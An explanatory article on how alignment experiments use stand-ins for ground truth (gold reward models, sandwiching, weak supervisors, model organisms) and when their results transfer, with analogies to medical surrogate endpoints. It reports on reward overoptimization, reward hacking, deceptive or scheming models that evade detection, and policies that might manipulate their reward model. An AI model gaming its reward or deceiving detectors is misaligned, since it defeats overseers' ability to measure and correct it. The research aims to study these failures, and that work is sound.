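# Stand-ins for ground truth in AI alignment experiments, and when their results carry over

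## What stands in for ground truth, and why alignment experiments need it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers take a language model (a program that predicts text and, with further training, answers questions and carries out tasks), apply a method meant to make it more honest, more useful or safer, and measure whether the method worked. For this they need ground truth, the correct answer or true quality against which to score the model's output.

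For some tasks, ground truth is easy to get. A proof checker, for example, accepts or rejects a proof. But in the cases that matter most for alignment, people cannot tell a good output from a bad one, so nobody can score a method directly. Researchers therefore use a stand-in, which is whatever an experiment treats as ground truth because the real thing is missing or too hard to get. In all such experiments, it is hard to know how far a finding obtained with the stand-in also holds in the target setting, which is the situation the experiment should inform.

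### Why the truth is missing

To show where human supervision fails, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI model that is more capable than any programmer and writes a million lines of intricate code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A researcher who had trained the model to be honest would have no known correct answers to compare with the model's.

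*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though people may still judge them well. For example, almost anyone can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment of them is systematically flawed. Adding raters then helps little, because averaging removes random mistakes but not the ones raters share. One of the paper's examples is judging how much researchers can learn from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model about whether a different model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers who use stand-ins have to make this kind of judgment.

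Other truths are out of reach because checking them would be dangerous. Whether an advanced model would cause serious harm, given the opportunity, is a matter of fact, but nobody can safely give it that opportunity. Tests in a safe setting provide only limited evidence. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that a model skilled at deception will evade the methods meant to detect it, so a clean test result is consistent with either an honest model or a deceptive one. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, that might happen only after a developer has released the model.

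Ground truth can also be too expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied how far developers can train a model to score well on an imperfect reward model before the quality of its output falls. People could have judged that quality, but the effects were small and fitting a curve took many measurements, so the study would have needed a very large number of human judgments. Expense is the mildest form of the problem, because someone can later pay for a small amount of ground truth and check the results against it.

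### Training from human feedback

Many alignment experiments study or borrow from one training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the method's standard three-step pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

People first write examples of good responses, and developers train the model to imitate them. Next, the model produces several responses to the same prompt and people say which they prefer. From these comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. In the usual formulation, known as the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters:

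P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores one point higher, a person would choose it about 73 per cent of the time.

In the last step developers optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model is now what researchers call the policy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability for every action available in it. For a language model the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity that training maximizes is:

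average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimize. It draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score.

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the written examples, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final step, which involved no human labels. Nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes until developers collect fresh comparisons on the new policy's responses.

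So the method already contains two substitutions before any experimenter adds another. Human preferences stand for true quality, and the reward model stands for human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. Labelers who overlook an error will reward it, and the reward model will learn to do the same. If similar people then evaluate the finished model, they will overlook the error again. A shared error like this, which both the stand-in and the thing being tested make, does not show up in the results.

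The reward model is also vulnerable to overoptimization. Training a policy hard enough to raise an imperfect score leads it to produce responses that score well without being good, and true quality levels off or falls.

Training from human feedback is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes it alongside a newer technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which bases the reward on checking the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. This technique works where ground truth is available, but developers still depend on reward models and noisier data for style, judgment and preference.

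### The main stand-ins

Five designs recur in alignment experiments.

| Stand-in | What plays the truth | Who plays the overseer | What researchers measure | Target setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | The scores of one fixed reward model | A proxy reward model that learned from the gold model's labels | The gold score as optimization raises the proxy score | Training on real people's preferences |
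| Held-out human raters | Judgments of people who supplied no training data | The labelers whose comparisons trained the reward model | How often the raters prefer one model's outputs to another's | Use by a wider public |
| Sandwiching | Experts' answers, or an answer key | Non-experts with help from a model | Non-experts' accuracy with and without that help | People overseeing models that outperform every expert |
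| Weak model as supervisor | Correct labels from a dataset | A small model that labels examples for a larger one | Performance gap recovered: how much of the distance from the small model's score to the large model's ceiling the large model covers | People supervising models more capable than themselves |
| Model organism | A flaw that researchers planted | The people or tools that look for the flaw or try to remove it | Whether they find it or remove it | Models that may have acquired a flaw unnoticed |

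In all of these designs except human raters, the researchers know the truth, withhold it from the part of the experiment under test, and then use it to score the results. Sandwiching is the clearest case. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed choosing tasks on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then helping the less capable group reach the verdicts of the more capable one. Her leading example was to test whether people without medical training could get sound medical advice from a language model if no doctor took part until the final marking.

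In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into an experiment, using the answer keys of existing test sets instead of experts. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that the withheld answers could also come from research problems that scientists solved only after the model's training data cutoff.

The weak-supervisor design needs no human participants. A small model stands in for the human overseer, and a large one stands in for the model that people would struggle to supervise. Burns and colleagues also train the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could do, and they note that such labels will not exist for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. Model organisms, named after the animals used in laboratory biology, are models that researchers deliberately give a property such as deceptiveness.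 Because the researchers know the property is there, they can test whether a given technique detects it.

Cotra asked what would follow sandwiching once a model beats all humans at a task and no reference remains for comparison. She was very unsure, but her starting assumption was that techniques that had worked for the less capable group had a good chance of continuing to work. Each of the five designs relies on some version of this assumption about transfer.

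### Four kinds of validity

A bet of this sort can fail in several ways, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) names. The paper is about a shortage of computing power. Hardly anyone can afford to train a frontier model repeatedly to learn what one change does, so researchers experiment on something cheaper and extrapolate. The paper adapts four kinds of validity from the social sciences, and they apply just as well when ground truth is scarce. In its terms, a treatment is the change whose effect the researcher wants to know, and an outcome is the property that the change should affect.

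Statistical validity concerns whether an estimate from a finite, noisy sample is reliable. Bowman and colleagues had five participants for each task and 100 questions in each experiment. A single score near 70 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about nine points either way from the choice of questions alone.

A study has internal validity if its estimate reflects a causal effect. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, the two models had the same architecture and differed only in the fine-tuning on human data. At equal size, that fine-tuning is the natural explanation for any difference in raters' judgments. A comparison between two companies' products would have been confounded by differences in size, data and age.

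Even a genuine effect found in an experiment may not hold in the target setting, a concern known as external validity. Burns and colleagues raise it about their own design. Their large models were trained on a great deal of human writing during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which may have made human-level ability unusually easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge might be less accessible, and the same weak supervision might then recover less of it.

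A study has construct validity if what the researchers manipulated and measured is what the research question is about. Gao and colleagues were interested in human preferences but measured the score of a large reward model. If that model scores long answers higher than people would, its score can rise without the answers getting better.

König and colleagues concede that the line between external and construct validity can blur. They draw it by asking whether the causal question has stayed the same. If an experimenter applies the same treatment to a smaller model and measures the same outcome, the question is unchanged and the concern is external validity. Substituting a different treatment or outcome may change the question itself, which raises a concern about construct validity. In their example from privacy research, experimenters often fine-tune a model on private data in several passes,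 although the data would typically appear only once in pretraining. Repetition strengthens memorization, so these experiments overstate how much a model leaks. A similar doubt applies to model organisms when researchers use fine-tuning to plant a behaviour that they fear would arise in some other way.

Improving one kind of validity can weaken another. The gold reward model provides as many labels as needed, which almost eliminates the statistical problem that led Gao and colleagues to use it. But it does so by replacing the people whose preferences the research was ultimately about.

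### Two questions for every stand-in

An experiment's design often supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a range of realism for planted flaws. At the least realistic end, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which proves only that a model can. At the most realistic end, the misbehaviour appears despite training meant to discourage it, which is evidence about how likely it is to arise in practice. The model might behave identically in both cases.

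What happened when somebody checked the result elsewhere? The check might use other models, systems in public use, a corrected version of the original set-up, or people in place of the gold model. Even a carefully designed experiment needs this check. König and colleagues stress that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that the findings hold for large ones, so someone has to run the larger experiment. Their most direct remedy for any doubtful approximation is to run the ideal experiment and see whether the results agree.

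Researchers can use that remedy if they lacked only money. If nobody can judge the output, they have to rely on indirect checks, which are most useful when they don't repeat the assumptions of the first experiment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find a new model free of scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how such models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten findings can be wrong.

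## What must hold for a result to carry over

A result carries over when an effect measured in an experiment matches the corresponding effect in the target setting. König and colleagues express this as a set of equations for research on large models. The equations depend on what the experimenter has replaced.

### The transfer condition

A training recipe, in their terms, is everything that a developer controls in training, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. If a treatment a changes the recipe ψ, for instance by adding mathematics problems to the data, its effect on an outcome y is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it:

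τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

E denotes an average over the randomness remaining in training, and ∅ means no change. The formula includes the recipe because the same change can have different effects in different recipes. For example, extra mathematics problems might raise a small model's reasoning score by five points but not a large model's, if it has already been trained on many such problems.

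A result from a cheaper proxy recipe ψ′ is externally valid if the effect is the same as under the target recipe ψ:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

Alternatively, researchers may keep the recipe and replace the outcome y with a substitute y′. The condition is then:

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y′; ψ)

If this equation fails, the study lacks construct validity. A parallel condition covers substitute treatments.

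Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, list four ways a study can differ from its target: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Alignment experiments often make several substitutions at once. A gold reward model is a substitute outcome. When a small model supervises a large one, its labels are a substitute treatment, since people would do the labelling in the target setting. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel argue that a general causal claim needs assumptions about internal, construct and external validity together. A flawless randomized comparison therefore cannot make up for an outcome that measures something other than what the claim is about.

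König and colleagues take the target outcome as given, for example a full benchmark score that researchers estimate from a few of the questions to save money. Their analysis does not cover whether the benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which is often the main difficulty in alignment.

Each equation has one side that can be measured only on the target, so experiments on proxies alone cannot establish transfer. The record for small models is mixed. König and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek LLM accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. But several groups found that such scaling laws, which extrapolate from small models to large ones, hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Small models can also mislead researchers about which data to use once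 other training settings change. And if an ability appears only above a certain size, researchers cannot learn about it from experiments on smaller models. Agreement among many small models does not rule out any of these problems.

### A worked example of shared error

A small numerical example illustrates shared error. Suppose the true quality of a model's response is T. The gold reward model gives the response the score T + B, where B is a bias, a tendency to overrate some responses and underrate others. The proxy reward model learns from the gold model's labels and adds its own noise N, so its score is T + B + N. T, B and N are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. T has a variance of 1, and B and N each have a variance of 0.5.

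gold score = T + B

proxy score = T + B + N

The variance of the proxy score is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. With bell curves like these, each component's expected contribution to a given proxy score is proportional to its share of the variance. True quality accounts for half the variance, so responses with a proxy score of 4 have an expected true quality of 2. The gold score accounts for three quarters, so their expected gold score is 3.

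Comparing the proxy score of 4 with the gold score of 3 gives a loss of 1, but the real loss is 2. The comparison misses half the loss because the proxy model has inherited the gold model's bias, which cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. In general, the share of the loss that the comparison detects is the variance of N divided by the combined variance of N and B.

Better training of the proxy makes this worse. If more labels reduce the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.1, then at a proxy score of 4 the expected gold score is now 3.75 and expected true quality is 2.5. The experimenter finds a loss of 0.25 and may conclude that the problem is nearly solved, but the real loss is 1.5, six times as large.

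Finding out whether the gold model is biased requires measuring true quality independently of it, because further analysis of the same scores can't settle the question. In the original example, the gold and proxy scores would look exactly the same if true quality had a variance of 1.5 and the gold model had no bias, but expected true quality at a proxy score of 4 would then be 3 instead of 2.

The example is mild because true quality still rises with the proxy score, though only half as fast. Under heavy optimization, the bias may not stay independent of everything else, since a policy can learn to produce whatever both reward models overrate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared by their reward models may limit how well their results transfer.

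### Four kinds of conclusion

How much shared error matters depends on what researchers want to conclude.

The easiest conclusion to support is that a failure can occur. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in 1983 on the grounds that they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. One genuine instance is enough, and the effect does not have to be the same size as in the target setting. A fall in the gold score during training may not be a genuine instance, since the policy may merely have stopped producing something that the gold model overrated. Reading some of the outputs might show whether true quality fell. To say that the failure can also occur in the target setting, researchers have to assume that the conditions that produced it can arise there. Failing to find a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot occur, since the experiment may lack something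 that the target has.

For a claim that one method beats another, the sign of the difference must carry over. In the notation of the worked example:

difference in gold score = difference in T + difference in B

When a gold model compares two methods, a bias that affects both equally cancels out, so even a badly biased gold model can rank them correctly. The ranking is wrong when the bias favors the worse method by more than the gap in true quality. Suppose one method raises true quality by 1 and gains nothing from the bias. A rival raises true quality by only 0.6 but also makes responses longer, which adds another 0.7 to its gold score. The rival's gold score rises by 1.3 and the first method's by 1, so the gold model ranks the worse method higher.

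Researchers who report the size of an effect, or a law that relates it to something else, need more than the right sign. The difference in B must be zero, or they must know it well enough to subtract it, and for a law this must hold over the whole range the law covers. Egami and Hartman separate generalizing the sign of an effect from generalizing its size, which requires stronger assumptions, and they describe the sign as a practical compromise when the size can't be generalized. In the worked example, an experimenter would correctly conclude that optimizing the proxy improves the responses but would misjudge the size of the improvement.

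A detection tool's accuracy depends on both the tool and the cases it is used on. Suppose a tool flags 90 per cent of flawed models and 5 per cent of sound ones. In a test on 1,000 models, half of them flawed, it raises 475 flags, of which 450 are correct. If only 10 of 1,000 models in the target setting are flawed, it raises about 59 flags, of which only 9 are correct. The share of correct flags drops from 95 to 15 per cent, even though the tool still flags the same percentages of flawed and sound models. This calculation assumes that both rates carry over, which requires real flaws to leave the same traces as those in the test, and sound models in the target setting to resemble the test's sound models.

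### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical trials have long used surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of outcomes that matter to patients, such as how long they live. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20 to 78 per cent of trials rely mainly on a surrogate, depending on the disease and the definition. Such trials are usually shorter, smaller and cheaper.

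The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) became a standard warning about surrogate measures. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death, and some drugs could suppress those beats. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and found an effective one for 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 of 755 against 26 of 743. The two drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though every patient in the comparison had first shown suppression of the extra beats, the surrogate measure.

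In the year of the preliminary report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. An outcome deserves the name of surrogate only if a test for an effect of treatment on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice this means that, among patients with the same surrogate history, the true endpoint should not depend on which treatment they received:

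P(true endpoint | surrogate, treatment) = P(true endpoint | surrogate)

The drugs in CAST evidently affected survival by some route other than the heartbeats that they suppressed, so the criterion failed.

The worked example above satisfies this condition. The proxy score differs from the gold score only by unrelated noise, so an experimenter who knows a response's gold score learns nothing more about its true quality from the proxy. Expected true quality is always two thirds of the gold score, so a gold score of 3 goes with an expected true quality of 2. The experimenter could estimate that ratio from a modest number of trustworthy human judgments and use it to correct every gold score. But if the proxy model learned the gold model's bias more easily than the part of the gold score that tracks quality, perhaps because length is easier to learn than accuracy, bias would account for more of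 the gold score in responses that score well on the proxy. Applying the ratio measured on ordinary responses would then overstate their quality.

A high correlation between surrogate and true endpoint is not enough to meet the criterion. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) shows that a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the true endpoint even when the two are perfectly correlated within each group of a trial. Suppose that the severity of a disease equals the surrogate in the control group and twice the surrogate in the treated group. If treatment lowers the average surrogate from 10 to 8, average severity rises from 10 to 16. The paper also gives a real example, cholesterol, which worked as a surrogate for one class of drug but failed for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease, whereas hormone replacement therapy with estrogen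 and progestin lowers cholesterol but increases heart disease.

Reward models raise the same problem. Developers commonly check how often a reward model agrees with people on a fixed set of responses, which corresponds to a correlation within one group. That agreement does not show whether the reward model will correctly rank two training methods, because each method produces new kinds of responses.

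Manyara and colleagues call Prentice's criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice". One common alternative is to collect many trials that measured both endpoints and check whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true endpoint. The alignment counterpart would be a set of training methods that both a reward model and people had scored. The results in cancer research have been modest. According to a review that Manyara and colleagues cite, 52 per cent of the surrogates used in trials had a correlation of 0.7 or less with the effect on overall survival, and only 23 per cent reached 0.85. A good result for one population or type of treatment also doesn't guarantee a good result for others.

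They therefore advise investigators to record the true endpoint as well, even in a trial too small or short to rely on it. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax delayed the worsening of patients' multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but was also associated with more deaths. The investigators discovered this because they had also tracked survival.

### The validity of animal models

Laboratory animals stand in for patients as well as for outcomes. Green (2024), in *Animal Models of Human Disease*, describes three ways researchers judge them. An animal model has face validity if its symptoms resemble those of the human disease. It has construct validity if a similar causal mechanism produces the symptoms. König and colleagues use that term more broadly. It has predictive validity if what happens in the animal, such as its response to a drug, predicts what happens in people.

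A model can have one kind of validity without the others. Chimpanzees share about 99 per cent of their protein-coding genetic sequences with humans, but researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found that chimpanzees infected with HIV did not develop the symptoms of AIDS. By contrast, laboratories once used rabbits, and later frogs, as pregnancy tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) explains that these animals provided evidence of pregnancy because they reacted to human hormones, although they were not models of human reproduction.

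The same distinctions apply to AI models with a planted flaw. A model that researchers have trained to lie may have face validity but lack construct validity, which could invalidate a study of how deception develops. A study of whether a detector works depends directly on predictive validity, because the planted flaw has to set off the detector in the same way a natural one would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that surrogate organisms in general have to respond to manipulation as their targets would.

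Resemblance also has drawbacks. Green recounts a dispute in epilepsy research over whether the best animal is a rat with spontaneous seizures, as in patients, or one in which experimenters induce them. Induced seizures are less lifelike, but they let researchers isolate a cause. Standardization has a similar trade-off. Inbred laboratory animals make results easier to reproduce, but they may represent a varied population less well, and some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again to make them more realistic. If many teams test their methods on the same model organism, their results may agree with one another without being good evidence about other models.

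### The regress

Medical researchers can eventually count deaths or test a drug on patients. If nobody can observe the true outcome in the target setting, researchers have to argue instead that the experiment resembles the target in the respects that matter. But they would need to know a lot about how the target behaves to be sure of that.

Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains it with a causal chain. In the experimental population, X causes Z and Z causes Y. To be sure that X also causes Y in the target population, a researcher could check whether both links exist there, but would then no longer need the experiment. The target population may also have different amounts of the same factors, the factors may have stronger or weaker effects, or a causal link may be missing. Statistical adjustment for the amounts helps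 only if the causal links and the strength of the effects match.

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes a partial way out proposed by the philosopher Daniel Steel, which is to compare only the stages of a process at which the experiment and the target are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but had not been found to do so in mice, and testing them on people would have been unethical. So scientists compared how the three species break the poison down. Mice neutralize it very effectively at a late stage and rats do not. Humans turned out to be like rats, so the rat was the better guide.

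Khosrowi doubts that this strategy works for predictions. Scientists had already observed liver cancer in people exposed to aflatoxins and wanted to know its cause. Predicting the effect of something nobody has yet tried in the target population is harder, especially from the quantitative data economists prefer, because the relevant differences may not appear until someone tries it. Alignment researchers usually face this harder task, since they want to know how a method will work on models that don't exist yet.

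A direct test of transfer needs ground truth in the target setting. Where there is none, researchers can test transfer on a series of cases that still have ground truth, each closer to the target than the one before. They can move from a gold reward model to human raters, from small models to larger ones, or from problems with known answers to problems that experts solve only later. If they instead compared their result with a second stand-in, they would need a reason to trust that one too, and the same problem would recur.

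Such a series can show whether an effect stays the same, shrinks or reverses as the cases get harder. If a method's advantage shrinks at every step, researchers have reason to distrust it at the next. Even if the advantage holds steady, they must assume that it continues into the cases nobody can check.

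## Gold reward models: a simulated judge in place of people

Some experiments treat the scores of one reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. This approach goes back to the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues, and many later experiments have reused that study's design.

### The original experiment

The gold model was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. A language model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the response with the higher gold score always counted as better, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human labels. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons this way and kept back a tenth for testing.

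They then trained proxy reward models on these labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the proxies are smaller because a small model imitating a large one simulates a large reward model imitating people.

Finally, the researchers optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They tracked the gold score, which did not influence the optimization, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. Both scores rose at first. With further optimization, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

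One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. So the gold model also ranked a wrong answer, the pothole, above the right one, the sponge. Averaging over many prompts removes such errors only if they aren't all biased in the same direction.

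### The two laws

To describe these curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how much optimization had taken place. They used the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the responses y that π writes

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If every response that the new policy writes is e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was under the old one, the divergence is 1 nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Best-of-n sampling needs no measurement, because a formula gives the divergence (strictly, an upper bound on it):

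KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

KL behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers worked with its square root, d. The gold score R then followed a different law for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

For best-of-n, a is the initial rate at which the gold score improves, and b sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. They have similar roles in reinforcement learning, but their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

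For best-of-n, the gold score has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b) with a score of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and equals b times that distance. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently, returning to zero at e (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

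Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The score is 1.18 with 100 samples and about 1.16 with 60,000, so a developer who drew 600 times as many samples would get slightly worse responses.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The law then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. They checked that a fit to the early part of each curve predicted the later part, but they had not fixed the law's form in advance. The law also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point. They found no satisfactory law for the proxy score.

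### What changes the curve

Larger proxies did better. As proxy size increased, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly enough to predict the peak gold score for each size. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* had the same value for every proxy, and only *b* fell with size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

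Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

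Developers use the KL penalty to limit overoptimization. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much as stopping training early would have done. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to interpret a and b.

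In a regressional Goodhart effect, as in the earlier worked example, noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise by less than the proxy score. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so the researchers take the difference between its slope and a as the size of this effect. But such noise only slows the rise of the gold score, so something else must explain the fall.

Their main candidate is an extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimization pushes responses outside the range where the proxy is reliable. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would favor length even where extra words add nothing. The researchers attribute most of b to this effect. On that reading, larger proxies have a smaller b because they are more robust on unfamiliar responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) builds an artificial version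 of the effect with a proxy that matches the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, whose order it reverses.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found direct evidence for the extremal reading. They sorted the responses a policy wrote during training into familiar ones and unfamiliar ones, which contained words that were very unlikely given the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better 75.91 per cent of the time on familiar responses, but only 58.10 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones, not far above chance. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as training went on. But the gold model had learned from a limited dataset too, so its judgments of strange responses may also be less reliable.

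Collecting more labels of the same kind may not fix the problem. Ackermann and colleagues show that if a proxy cannot represent human preferences exactly, even training it on unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's responses will generally not make it the best available proxy for a later policy. They address this by giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's.

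Another option is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total is:

R = k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The extra term, b d log k, grows more slowly with each added round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds and found a similar pattern, with overoptimization shrinking from round to round and most methods gaining little after the third. But the formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. In the experiment, restarting from the original policy every time was safer, because policies that had overoptimized early often failed to recover.

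### Three limits

Of the three reasons for caution that Gao and colleagues name, the most basic is that their experiment measures only the mismatch between the proxy and its labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Another is that the reward models may share errors because they all had the same architecture.

Finally, the policies were too weak to produce an adversarial Goodhart effect, in which a policy manipulates the proxy. The researchers expected that more capable systems might one day do this and that their laws might then break down.

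### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make them harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimized the policy against their average score, the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, since human labelers often disagree at about that rate.

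The two cautious methods, taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger to avoid overoptimization, and its policy had a noticeably lower final gold score.

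Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using real human preference data. They pretrained five models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times. On familiar data, the resulting reward models were almost equally accurate. But when one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choice more highly than models from other runs did. Reward models from the same pretraining run therefore share errors, and Coste and colleagues had varied only the fine-tuning.

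Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better but still shared errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants overused formulaic answers. The researchers used a larger reward model as their main evaluator. Because it had learned from the same data as the other reward models, they also asked PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare responses.

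In a later experiment, an ensemble did worse than a single proxy. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, combined two proxies from different model families and rewarded the policy with the lower of their scores. Language-model judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 66.6 per cent after training on one proxy. So whether an ensemble beats a single proxy depends on how researchers build the ensemble and which judge they use.

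### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They have no proxy score to overoptimize, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall.

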